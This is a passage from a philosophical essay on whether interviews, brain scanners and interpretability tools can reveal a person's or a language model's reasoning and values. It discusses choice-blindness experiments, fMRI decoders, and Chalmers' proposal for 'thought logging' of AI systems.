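More recent experiments suggest that many people notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between pairs of photographs, and on eight trials showed them the wrong picture for five seconds before asking for their reasons. People objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick, gave everyone a sheet with all the pairs, and asked which had been swapped. People picked out 84% of the swaps and, on average, wrongly picked fewer than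 one other pair each. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had just given reasons for whatever picture appeared.

The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils were wider after swaps than after correct pictures, even when people hadn't objected. The researchers could conclude little about swaps that people neither mentioned nor later identified, because there were too few of them.

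These results expose a weakness in the card trick experiment. The Swedish researchers let people sort through the photographs only if they first said they had noticed something, so anyone too polite or embarrassed to say so would have been counted as missing the swap. The results don't invalidate the experiment, though, because the card trick is more deceptive than a computer screen and gave people less time to look.

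Whether people speak up also depends on how much they trust the experimenter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted 53 of 77 students with a fake computer error. An actor came to fix it and behaved either competently or incompetently. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had seen the actor behave incompetently clicked a button to say they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had seen him behave competently and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. The students may have looked harder once they distrusted the experiment, or they may have been readier to blame it for a mismatch they would have noticed anyway.

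A participant may know that she chose the other picture but justify this one to be helpful. She has then misled the experimenter without being wrong about herself. What people say about themselves in conversation may still be unreliable, because if they will justify a choice they know they didn't make when a stranger seems to expect it, they may do the same for a friend.

### Half an hour on a three-second choice

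Claire Petitmengin, a French researcher, thought people failed to notice the swaps because nobody had helped them return to the moment of choosing. She and her colleagues used a method that Pierre Vermersch had developed in France, which they called the elicitation interview and which now usually goes by the name of micro-phenomenological interviewing. It works roughly like this:

1. The interviewer settles on one particular occasion, and brings the person back to it whenever he drifts into generalities or justifications.
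2. She helps him relive it by asking what he was seeing, hearing and feeling at the start. She takes it as a good sign if he looks away into space, speaks more slowly, and uses concrete words.
3. She turns his attention from what he was thinking about to how he was doing it, for example from a face to the way he looked at it.
4. She asks what happened first and what happened next, and then what was going on at a single moment, without suggesting answers.
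5. She takes him through the same moment again, in finer detail each time. She never asks "why", because that invites him to justify himself.

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the card trick with 30 management or engineering students. Each student made up to fifteen choices, with up to three swaps. After two of the swaps, the student turned the photograph over straight away and explained the choice. After the other, the photograph stayed face down during an interview of 17 to 45 minutes before the student turned it over.

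| When the student identified the swap | No interview (48 swaps) | Interview (25 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the photograph | 5 | 8 |
| At the end, at once and clearly | 4 | 9 |
| At the end, with more prompting or less certainty | 7 | 3 |
| Never | 32 | 5 |

Overall, students detected 80% of the swaps with an interview and 33% without. (The researchers elsewhere count 24 swaps with an interview and 46 without, which makes little difference.) But even after spending half an hour recalling their choice, most students said nothing when they turned over the wrong face. Many identified the swap only when the experimenter had explained the trick or was about to. By then the interview had made that trial easy to single out, and the researchers give "This was when you asked me a lot of questions" as an example of a student's answer. Immediate detection, at 32% with an interview and 10% without,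 avoids this problem, but those figures rest on only thirteen cases.

Better attention during the choice can't easily explain the difference, because the students didn't know which choices would lead to an interview and took about three seconds either way. One interview might still have taught them to look harder at later faces. The researchers argue against this because detection did not rise in later trials, but they ended a student's session as soon as the student openly noticed a swap, so the most observant students had often left by then.

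Attention during the report is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers asked the students without an interview to look at the photograph carefully, but those students had the wrong face in front of them while they explained their choice, so they could answer just by describing what they saw. During an interview, the photograph was face down, so it couldn't mislead the students, and they had only their memories to go on. Thirty silent minutes with the photograph face down might have helped too, though people usually forget more as time passes.

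Petitmengin and colleagues agree that memory explains the result. They think students detected the swaps because they had repeatedly recalled the pictures, and that the many questions produced the detail in the students' descriptions. They then infer that the descriptions of choosing must also rest on reliable memories. That doesn't follow, because a student may remember a woman's earrings well enough to know that he has the wrong photograph and still invent an account of how he compared her with the other woman.

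The interviewer also knew which photograph was wrong. The researchers point out that she couldn't influence a choice the student had already made, and that transcripts would show any hints about the faces. They thought that if she wanted the student to notice the swap, she would only apply the method more carefully. But a transcript doesn't record a meaningful pause as the student reaches for the photograph.

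Some better evidence suggests that the descriptions were accurate. Students who described a choice as immediate had taken 1.2 seconds on average, while those who described trouble deciding had taken 4.5 seconds. Some students said they compared features such as noses and chins, while others said they imagined meeting each woman and noticed how they felt. All those who missed the swap had described choosing by feeling, which would make sense if they had paid less attention to the features. But very few students missed it, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into types themselves. They suggested recording eye movements as a further check.

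It can be hard to tell whether interview questions recover an experience or reshape the description of it. One student, Rodolphe, told the interviewer that when he saw the face he liked, he said to himself that the other would need something to compete with her. The interviewer asked whether he had said this in his head. After a pause he called it a reflex, then said he had put no words to it and that it was "pure emotions". He may have added the words in retelling the choice and dropped them with the help of the questions, or he may have said something to himself and come to doubt it because of the questions. He had chosen in two seconds, and there is no other record of what went through his mind.

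The experiment supports guided recall more than dialogue. The interviewer directed the students' attention but tried not to supply or correct their answers, so a recorded voice giving the same instructions might have worked nearly as well. The researchers thought people might learn to recall their experiences this way on their own.

In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) defend a more modest position, granting that one person's report may be flawed if readers take it as a complete and objective account of a cognitive process. They think sceptics and defenders of introspection may not contradict each other, because the two sides expect different things from it. A student could then describe well what choosing was like for him and still be wrong about what produced the choice.

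### Beeps and interviews

The American psychologist Russell Hurlburt tried to rely less on memory. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, a participant carries a beeper that goes off at random times during his day. When he hears it, he immediately jots down a few notes on whatever was in his experience just before the beep. After about half a dozen beeps, and within a day, an interviewer asks him what, if anything, he was experiencing at each moment. She asks follow-up questions to make sure she has understood, but tries to put aside her own expectations and doesn't ask for causes or for generalisations about his life. The participant repeats the procedure on several days because Hurlburt thinks people need practice at it.

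If a beep had gone off when the auctioneer called four hundred pounds, the bidder might have written "mouth dry, looking at green coat". We could not tell from the note why his mouth was dry. But he would have written it before his friend suggested that he was jealous, so we could later use it to check whether he had noticed his rival at the time or added him to his account over lunch.

Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tested the method together and published the results as *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007). They interviewed a young woman they called Melanie about moments when her beeper had gone off, and printed the interviews along with their disagreements about how far to believe her.

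Schwitzgebel doubted that people know even their present experience well, and he thought an interview could make matters worse. A person can infer from a question what sort of answer the interviewer hopes for, and a cooperative person will try to provide it. Once she has described a vague image in detail, she may remember the detail as part of the image. She may also fill gaps with her general beliefs about what minds are like. Even a careful interviewer can suggest an answer by accident. Petitmengin and colleagues illustrate their technique with a question about whether someone was focusing only on a woman's eyes or perhaps seeing the whole face, which offers two answers to a person who may have had none before being asked.

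He also pointed to the early history of psychology. Around 1900, psychologists in Würzburg reported thoughts without images, while Edward Titchener's laboratory in the United States found images or sensations in what looked like the same kind of thinking. Both groups trained their observers carefully. If training produced opposite results in different laboratories, it may have taught observers what to say. Hurlburt replied that the observers had described much the same experiences, but the psychologists had interpreted them differently.

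That reply, if correct, supports Hurlburt's method of keeping theory out of the interview. But it doesn't remove the worry about the effects of practice. Melanie might describe her experience more clearly on the fourth day because she had learned to notice it, or because she had learned which descriptions satisfied her two interviewers. Notes help only with the details they record. The bidder's notes might confirm that he was looking at the green coat but leave out whether he had pictured its owner carrying off the clock in colour or in black and white.

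### What talking can change

A conversation over lunch may change the bidder's memory of what he felt at the sale, or what he wants at the next one, but it can't change what he felt at the time. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believe they have freely agreed to write such an essay tend to move towards the view they defend in it. When Bem and McConnell asked the students what they had thought a week earlier, those whose opinions had changed gave their new opinion as the old one. They had changed their minds by writing, without noticing and without anyone arguing with them. Grassi and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which people's preferences changed after researchers presented them with choices they had not made.

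This is a particular danger when a friend offers an explanation. If the bidder accepts that he was jealous and then tells the story to three other people, he may become surer of it each time without having learned anything. Psychoanalysts faced the same problem with suggestion. Something he said or wrote before she offered the explanation, such as the letter to his sister, would be better evidence.

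People's reports of their experience deserve some trust when the moment was recent and brief and the questions were open. They deserve more trust about the main things people noticed than about fine detail. The card experiment suggests that interviews can help people recall what they saw, but none of these studies directly measured whether an interview made a description of experience itself more accurate. None of this counts against the view that people know their experience from within, since holders of that view already accept that people can misdescribe it.

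**Reports of reasons** are less reliable because they usually include a claim about causes. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) sets out the theory that people know their own thoughts by interpretation, much as they know other people's. On this theory, the bidder has evidence his friend lacks, such as the words and pictures in his own mind. If he remembers thinking "not him again" just before he raised his hand, that is good evidence of rivalry, and his friend can get it only by asking. But he may have had that thought and still bid for the profit. Conversation can bring out such evidence and lead him to give up a reason that doesn't fit, but it can't show him an influence that neither of them suspects, such as the position of the stockings.

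### How to tell the difference

To find out whether an interview reveals or alters, researchers would need a record of the original event that the interview could not affect. They might ask several hundred people to choose between pairs of paintings while a camera tracks their eyes. Each person would write a short note about the choice before anyone questioned them. The researchers would keep the paintings out of sight from then on, and assign people at random to one of these groups:

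- People in one group would spend twenty minutes alone, writing answers to the prompts an interviewer would have used.
- Another group would have an interview with someone who knew nothing about the choice.
- The last group would have an interview with someone whom the researchers had misled, for example by telling her that nearly everyone looks at the left-hand painting first.

If interviews reveal what happened, both interviewed groups should give more accurate descriptions of where they looked than they gave in their notes, whatever the interviewer believed. If interviews alter people's accounts, those who met the misled interviewer should start to remember looking left. If the people who wrote alone did as well as the second group, the improvement would have come from recalling the choice, not from talking to someone. Researchers could test whether explaining a choice changed what people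 liked by offering the same pairs a week later to everyone and to a further group who had not been asked to explain anything.

Testing reports of reasons would take more work, because a camera can't record why someone made a choice. The researchers could have each person make many choices between pictures that differ in size, colour, subject and position, and use those choices to estimate which features influenced that person. They could then see whether an interview brought the person's explanations closer to the estimate.

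Experience is even harder to check. Researchers could press metal plates of different warmth against people's arms, without telling them or the interviewer the temperatures, and check whether their later descriptions put the plates in the right order. That would test whether an interview preserved differences in what people felt. But a thermometer measures only the plate's temperature, and the same plate may feel hotter to someone who has just come in from the snow than to someone who has been sitting by a fire.

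## Can an instrument observe reasoning or values?

A camera can record where someone looked and a thermometer can record how warm a plate was, but neither records why he chose a painting. Some people conclude from such examples that no instrument observes reasoning or values directly. This claim could mean at least three things.

They may mean that present instruments are too crude. Functional MRI (fMRI), the method used in most research on decoding thoughts, measures changes in blood flow, which lag seconds behind the nerve cell activity that causes them. Each point in the image covers a great many cells. If crudeness is the only problem, a better scanner could solve it.

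Or they may mean that a researcher always has to infer a thought or value from an instrument's reading, and so never observes it. This objection would apply even to a perfect scanner, because someone would still have to work out what its readings showed.

They may also mean that what a thought is about isn't wholly in the head being scanned. Even a perfect scan, perfectly analysed, would then leave something out.

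### Looking into the Sun

Physicists sometimes call what they infer from instrument readings direct observation. The American philosopher Dudley Shapere discussed an example in 1982. Sunlight carries little information about what is happening now at the Sun's centre, because energy from the core takes tens or hundreds of thousands of years to reach the surface, according to Discover's *The Solar Neutrino Problem*. But the core also produces neutrinos, particles that interact so rarely that the Sun's own matter stops or deflects only one in every 100 billion, as Scientific American reported in 1969. In an experiment that began in 1967, the American chemist Raymond Davis tried to catch some in 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid, nearly a mile underground. Now and then a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into argon, and Davis counted the argon atoms.

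Shapere counted neutrino detection as direct observation of the Sun's core, even though it takes a lot of theory to get from a few argon atoms to the core. *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction* (Ahmed, 2025) gives his definition, on which people observe something directly if a suitable receptor receives information from it and the information arrives without interference. Shapere imagined a philosopher objecting that this involves too much inference to be observation. He replied that a result isn't doubtful just because it was calculated, and that there must be a specific reason to doubt it.

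Shapere's example turned out to be more complicated than it looked. Davis found only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted, and physicists later established that many of them change type on the way to Earth, into types his tank could not detect. After allowing for this change, physicists could still learn about the Sun's core from neutrinos, and their theory of the core proved to be about right. *Shapere on Observation* objects that Shapere's definition is all or nothing while his examples are matters of degree, and that even an improved version doesn't give a sufficient condition for observing something.

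Ahmed goes further and argues that "direct" and "indirect" are a poor guide to how much to trust an observation. The light from the mountains of the Moon reached Galileo's telescope without interference, but many of his contemporaries doubted that he had seen mountains, because they rejected the assumptions he used to interpret the bright and dark patches. For Ahmed, an observation is trustworthy if its method and the theories it relies on are reliable, which people have to judge case by case. *Experience generalized* argues along similar lines that the authority of experience has always come from an unbroken physical connection with the thing observed, which an instrument can have too, and not from the human senses.

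A scanner has this kind of physical connection to a brain. If someone can observe the Sun's core with a tank of cleaning fluid, the need for inference doesn't by itself show that a neuroscientist can't observe a thought.

### Dots in a blood cell

Some instruments need less theory than the neutrino tank. In *Microscopes*, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one. Biologists learn to see with it by doing things, such as pushing a tiny glass needle into a cell and watching the cell wall burst. They kept trusting much of what they saw even after physicists changed their minds about how microscopes work.

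Hacking described small dots that an electron microscope shows in blood platelets. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the microscope produced them. Skaer mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so he could find the same part of the same cell again under a fluorescence microscope, which works on quite different physical principles. The dots appeared in the same places under both microscopes, and Skaer gave up his theory within five minutes of examining the pictures. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated processes had produced the same false pattern.

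Neuroscientists can make the same kind of check. If a pattern appears in both blood flow and the magnetic fields around the head, it probably comes from the brain and not the scanner. But Hacking pointed out that nobody needed to know what the dots were to make this check, and that microscopes alone would never settle what they were. Likewise, agreement between two brain scanners shows that a pattern is real, but not whether it has anything to do with wanting a clock.

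### From a busy region to a mental process

In 2006 the American psychologist Russell Poldrack criticised a common way of inferring mental processes from brain scans. Researchers scan people during a task, find that a brain region is active, and conclude that the people were using a mental process that earlier studies had linked with that region. This is called reverse inference because in most brain imaging studies researchers reason the other way, from a known task to the activity it produces.

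*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* uses Bayes' theorem to show how strong such an inference is:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of tasks that involve worrying about a loss and in 40% of tasks that don't. A researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that her new task involves such worry. Out of 100 tasks like hers, 50 would involve it, and the region would be active in 40 of those. It would also be active in 20 of the other 50. So if she finds the region active, the chance that her task involves worry is 40 out of 60, or about 67%.

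Now suppose she had thought there was only a 10% chance. The region would be active in 8 of the 10 tasks that involve worry and in 36 of the 90 that don't, so the chance would be 8 out of 44, or 18%. The scan nearly doubles the probability, but she would still be wrong more than four times out of five if she concluded that people doing her task were worrying about a loss.

The region is active in too many other tasks for this finding to be strong evidence of worry. If it were active in only 4% of the tasks without worry, the same finding would raise her estimate from 10% to 69%.

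Neuroscientists have made this mistake with the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, early work linked the region with conflict between competing responses, and many papers then took activity there as a sign of conflict. Researchers later found that it also becomes active when people make more physical or mental effort without any conflict. The article, which had to defend a reverse inference of its own, adds that rejecting all such inferences would be a mistake, and the arithmetic supports this.

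Moral reasoning is closer to the bidder's case. Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people while they considered moral problems, and used the results to support a theory that emotion and deliberate thought are separate sources of moral judgement. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* reports the objection that the brain regions involved take part in many different processes, so their activity is very weak evidence for the theory.

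Scans can bear on theories of reasoning in a more modest way. Suppose that, on one theory, people use the same process to judge whether an argument is valid and whether its conclusion is likely, and on another, they use different processes. If brain activity differs between the two tasks, that is evidence for the second theory, even if nobody knows what any of the regions do. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* calls this forward inference. It assumes that the same process wouldn't activate different regions in the two tasks, and both theories might still be wrong. It also compares kinds of reasoning, so it wouldn't help anyone find out what a particular person was thinking.

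### Decoding stories

A decoder uses patterns across thousands of points in the brain, so it can be far more selective than a test of whether one region is active. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas published the best-known language decoder in 2023. They scanned people listening to many hours of stories and built a model for each person that predicted brain activity from words. To decode a new scan, they used a language model, a program that predicts likely next words, to propose many continuations. The decoder kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched the scan.

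The decoder's output is a loose paraphrase and, as Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* notes, not an exact transcript. The decoder also worked to some extent when people imagined telling a story or watched silent films. Physics World reports that the text decoded during the films resembled descriptions written for people with impaired vision more closely than chance would explain.

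People could defeat the decoder quite easily. Doctrow's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* reports that the decoder could not reproduce a story while the listener was naming and imagining animals or telling a different story. It also failed on people it had not been trained on, producing results that the University of Texas at Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* calls unintelligible.

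The researchers have since adapted decoders to new people using less data from each. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, worked with three people and decoded each by using the other two as references. They played all three the same stories or silent films and used the responses to learn how to convert activity in one brain into the corresponding activity in another. They could then apply decoders trained on ten hours of the reference people's data. After 70 minutes of stories, the match between decoded and actual words was 9.2 standard deviations above chance, and after 70 minutes of silent films it was 8.3, compared with 15.3 for a decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data. These scores are too high to be luck, but they don't measure how many words were right.

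In *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2025) found that the method did not depend on data from any single region of the new person's brain. That person still has to cooperate, but Tang and Huth point out that someone who agrees to watch silent films in a scanner may not realise that the recordings could help to decode language.

Other researchers have studied what limits such decoders. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) used 13.5 hours of recordings from each of eight people and found that recording more from each person helped more than adding people. Its decoders were better at syntax than at meaning, and did worse on sentences rich in content. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* tried to identify single words from electrical and magnetic signals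 recorded outside the head. Its decoder's first choice from a vocabulary of 50 words was right 20% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. An earlier decoder that used an implant in the motor cortex reached 39.5%.

These decoders, which record from outside the head, worked on language that people were hearing or reading, except in the tests with films and imagined stories. Implants can turn paralysed people's attempted speech into text, but by then the person has already put the thought into words and is trying to say them.

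### Captions for a memory

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, decoded what people saw and remembered, without using any language they heard or tried to speak. Six people each spent about 17 hours in a scanner, nearly 12 of them watching some 2,000 short silent videos to train the decoder. The method works roughly like this:

1. Online workers write twenty captions for each video.
2. A language model converts the captions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
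3. The decoder learns to predict those numbers from a person's brain activity while he watches the video.
4. For a new video, a program starts from a meaningless word and repeatedly replaces or adds words, keeping the versions whose numbers come closest to the ones predicted from the brain. After a hundred rounds this usually gives a readable sentence.

Horikawa then checked whether the sentence was closer to the captions of the right video than to those of 99 others. This was true for about half the videos people had watched, compared with 1% expected by chance. When people closed their eyes and recalled a video, the best of them reached nearly 40%. Most of these results were averaged over five viewings or recollections, though the method also worked to some extent on a single one. Leaving out the brain's main language areas made little difference. Shuffling the words of the sentences made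 the match worse, which suggests that the decoder had captured something about who was doing what, rather than just a list of objects.

The videos showed ordinary scenes, so Horikawa could not tell whether the decoder would correctly describe a man biting a dog or would reverse it into the more familiar dog biting a man. He had also told the caption writers to describe what was visible and leave out emotional reactions, and the decoded sentences rarely mentioned feelings. He calls the method an "interpretive interface" and says it does not literally reconstruct what is in the mind. He notes that the long training may ensure consent for now, but that better ways of transferring decoders between people could change this.

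The decoder works for both seeing and remembering, but this doesn't show that it has found the thought itself. A reviewer of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI*, a study of decoders that work on both images and text, warned against a similar conclusion. People may picture a scene when they read about it, or silently describe a picture to themselves, and this could produce overlapping brain patterns without any common code for the meaning.

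None of these decoders detects reasoning. Suppose a future one decoded the sentence "That clock is cheap" from the bidder's brain activity. He might believe it, but he might also be hearing his neighbour say it, remembering a dealer saying it, or wondering whether it was true. Even if he believed it, researchers would need evidence that this belief led him to bid, as Davidson's example of the painting showed.

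### What the clock was worth to him

Researchers commonly measure what someone values in three ways. Economists who study revealed preference infer it from what people choose. Those who study stated preference ask people, for example, how much they would pay to keep a wood near their town. Neuroscientists look for brain activity that rises and falls with how much people want something.

Choices have the advantage that people pay for them, so they have less reason to pretend. But one choice fits many sets of values. Suppose the bidder pays £700 for the clock. Each row of this table, again with invented figures, would account for it:

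| What he cares about | What he expects a dealer to pay | Extra for his grandmother's sake | Extra to beat his rival | The most he would bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only profit | £800 | £0 | £0 | £800 |
| Profit and his grandmother | £600 | £200 | £0 | £800 |
| Profit and his rival | £600 | £0 | £200 | £800 |

A full record of his bids that afternoon would be the same in all three cases. His beliefs also differ in the first case, so an observer who doesn't know what he expects a dealer to pay can't even rule out that he cares only about money.

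Observing more choices would help distinguish these motives. If an identical clock with no family history came up and his rival bid £650 for it, the man who cares about his grandmother would let it go, and the other two would bid £700. If his grandmother's clock came up when his rival was away, the man who cares about the rival would stop at £600. But the observer chose these tests because she already had the grandmother and the rival in mind. If the man was trying to impress his sister, who sat at the back, the observer might never think of a test that would show it.

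If asked, he might mention the sister at once. But he may want to look generous, or may not know the answer, and he loses nothing by giving one. The experiments on stockings and photographs are a reason not to take his word as final.

Brain activity seems to offer only a partial way round both problems. When people in a scanner look at snacks, for example, activity in an area low behind the forehead tends to rise with the price they are willing to pay. But a signal that measures how much the bidder wants the clock would be equally strong in all three rows of the table. A decoder might detect that he was picturing his grandmother, but he could picture her without bidding for her sake. His values also last for years, including when he isn't thinking about clocks, while a scan records what his brain is doing at the time.

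Researchers also have to decide what a signal indicates. In *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, the researchers searched databases of earlier studies for psychological terms that consistently went with activity in a given place in the brain. They kept a term only if papers that did not mention it rarely reported activity there. This method deals well with the problem that many regions take part in many tasks, but it depends on the words earlier researchers chose to describe what their volunteers were doing. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* combines many studies because a single study may capture only the task.

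### Calibration

All these decoders learned from examples that somebody had already interpreted. Tang and Huth knew the words of the stories, Horikawa had captions, and researchers who look for value in the brain have prices. In *Inner experience in the scanner*, researchers asked a volunteer they call Lara to speak to herself silently, and found the activity they expected from inner speech. They also sorted her scans by her own reports of what was in her mind at random moments, collected with Hurlburt's beeper method.

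Some philosophers would say that a decoder's output means something only because people had already worked out what the training examples meant. On this view, people have to interpret first, and the decoder can at best repeat their interpretation.

The first part of this argument is right, but it doesn't follow that a decoder can only repeat what its makers already knew. Ahmed recalls Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Its ancestor, the thermoscope, showed changes in warmth but had no scale. People came to trust thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with what felt hot or cold, and later trusted them enough to correct their own senses. A deep cellar, for example, feels warm in winter and cool in summer, though its temperature hardly changes.

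We could come to use a decoder to correct people in the same way. Suppose a decoder can identify which of two things someone is picturing, and has been right in 95 out of 100 cases with clear instructions. The bidder, back in the scanner, says he was picturing the clock at a certain moment, but the decoder indicates the man in the green coat. If a note he wrote just afterwards also mentions the coat, it would be reasonable to trust the decoder's result over his report.

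But thermometers could be checked in ways that may not be available for decoders of reasons and values. Water freezes and boils at steady temperatures whatever anybody feels, and thermometers filled with different liquids could be compared with one another. Researchers can check a decoder of what people see against the video on the screen. For the bidder's rivalry, though, they can check a decoder only against what he says, writes and does, and they have to interpret all of that as well. They can still interpret it carefully, as the auction ledger showed.

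Physicists were also free to let temperature differ from how warm things feel, because they wanted a quantity that explains why metal expands and ice melts. Researchers don't have the same freedom with rivalry. If a reading they called "rivalry" had nothing to do with whom the bidder resents, whom he tries to beat and what he would do if the other man went home, they would have no reason to keep calling it that. So they could trust a decoder over some of what people say about their values, but if its readings contradicted everything people say and do, it wouldn't be measuring values. A mature neuroscience may replace words such as "rivalry" with new terms that predict bids very well, but the instrument would then be measuring something other than what people wanted to know about the bidder.

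### A copy of the clock

Today's instruments are too crude to observe reasoning or values, but that may change. We would also have to infer them from an instrument's readings, but every instrument requires inference, including those physicists call direct. A stronger objection is that meaning lies partly outside what an instrument measures.

The point applies to values as well as beliefs. If someone secretly swapped the clock for a perfect copy, the bidder's brain would respond to the copy just as it had to the original. But he wants the clock his grandmother owned, and he would be upset to learn he had the copy. Which clock he values depends partly on where each has been, and no scan of him would record that.

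This limit applies to more than minds. A banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, so even a forgery that matched it atom for atom would be a forgery. Shop machines that check banknotes work well anyway, because hardly any forgeries are that good. Similarly, the surviving claim rules out reading people's thoughts or values from a measurement alone, but a decoder could still detect them reliably if researchers knew enough about those people's language and circumstances.

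Davis also needed background knowledge, but the same knowledge applied to every neutrino. Much of what researchers would need to know about the bidder applies only to him, such as whose clock it was and who was wearing the green coat.

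## Reading the reasoning and values of language models

Suppose the bidder has a language model bid for him in an online auction, and it offers £400 for a clock. The model's engineers can record every number it computed to produce that bid. They can repeat the run exactly, or change one number and see whether the bid changes. No neuroscientist can do this with a brain, yet the engineers may still not know whether the model judged the clock to be cheap.

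Researchers who study these numbers call their work interpretability, but Dilthey would have called it explanation, because they mostly want to find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's behaviour.

Demichelis (2024), in *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI*, applies Dilthey's distinction to AI. He prefers the word "interpretability" to "explainability" because current techniques only estimate how much each input affected the result. But estimating causes, even roughly, is explanation rather than interpretation in Dilthey's sense. Demichelis is closer to Dilthey when he says that people need to know a society's history to understand the prejudices in a model's output.

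### Every number but no explanation

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations arranged in layers. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers that govern these calculations, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Nobody designs the method the network ends up using. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

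- The explanation is about the network itself, not the wider software that lets it search the web or place bids.
- It refers to things that are really there, not to convenient fictions.
- It follows the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- Evidence could show it to be false.

"The program wanted to please its client" doesn't meet these conditions, because it explains the bid by a purpose. It might still be true, but a researcher would have to find what in the network functions as the wanting. The definition also excludes explanations that only cite a general law, though Hempel would have accepted them.

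Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation is faithful to a network only as far as its intermediate steps match the network's own, so correct predictions are not enough. Suppose two clerks work out 15 × 12. One adds up twelve fifteens, and the other adds 150 and 30. Someone who thought both clerks used the first method would predict all their answers correctly and still be wrong about how the second clerk reached them.

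Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will but would still have to work out which patterns among the atoms mattered. The patterns that matter in a network, which researchers call features, don't appear in a list of weights, so someone has to propose them and test the proposal. One common technique assumes that only a few features are active at a time. How exact an explanation needs to be depends on whether a researcher wants to nudge the model or guarantee that it is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the whole field relies on the conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn.

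### From concepts to beliefs and wants

Suppose the engineers find that the concepts "clock" and "cheap" are active in the bidding program. The program may have judged that the clock is cheap, doubted it, wanted it to be so, or supposed it for the sake of argument. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) gives a more alarming example in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

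Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude to a proposition, roughly a claim that could be true or false. Chalmers therefore calls for propositional interpretability, which would find out both which claims a system represents and what attitude it takes to them. As a long-term goal he proposes "thought logging". A thought logger would take the full facts about a system's computation, with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and list its attitudes as they changed. His own example is a game of chess. A log for the auction might look like this:

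- Goal: buy the clock for less than a dealer would pay.
- Judgement (confidence 0.8): a dealer would pay £600.
- Goal: bid £400.
- Action: bid £400.

The log could never be complete, because anyone who believes that the clock is old also believes, in a sense, that it is old or broken, that it is old or green, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests listing only the active or important attitudes. Ideally the log would also record reasons, by linking each attitude to earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it. If Davidson was right that people act because of some of their reasons and not others, someone asking why the program made its bid would want to see those links.

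Chalmers avoids the question of whether such a system has a mind. He says that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and that this description is useful without crediting the thermostat with beliefs. This keeps the research out of a long dispute, but a reader then learns much less from an entry marked "goal" than she would if the word described a person.

Whoever builds the log also needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers groups the main ingredients of such theories into information, which is what a state correlates with, and use, which is what the state goes on to do. For example, some nerve cells carry information about edges because they fire when an edge is in view. He thinks that information explains the content of perceptions better than the content of ideas such as democracy, and that use often leaves several contents possible,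 so a good theory will probably need both.

### Towers, boards and boroughs

Some existing methods rely mainly on use. Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They then scrambled the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the answer changed, and restored the original activity one place at a time to see where doing so brought back "Paris". Researchers could make the model place the tower in Rome by adjusting a middle layer that mattered, and its output then included advice to fly there for people who wanted to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers concludes that the method has not found a robust representation of the fact. It also handles only one fact at a time, and he sees no sign yet that it can detect goals.

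Other researchers start with a piece of information and look for it in a network's activity. They train a probe, a simple program that learns to predict from that activity whether some statement is true. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes on a network that had learned to play the board game Othello, and the probes could identify which squares held black or white pieces. A probe might pick up a correlation that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the activity to represent a white piece in place of a black one. The network then made moves that fit the altered board. The probe and the edit together are better evidence than either alone. But the researchers could train the probes only because they knew where the pieces were, and nobody has a comparable record of the bidding program's goals.

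Feng and colleagues made probes less dependent on a fixed list of statements. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third detects signs that the network has linked a particular name to a particular country. Together they can recover "Greg lives in Italy" even though nobody trained a probe for that sentence. Chalmers finds this promising but still far from a method that could find a thought nobody expected.

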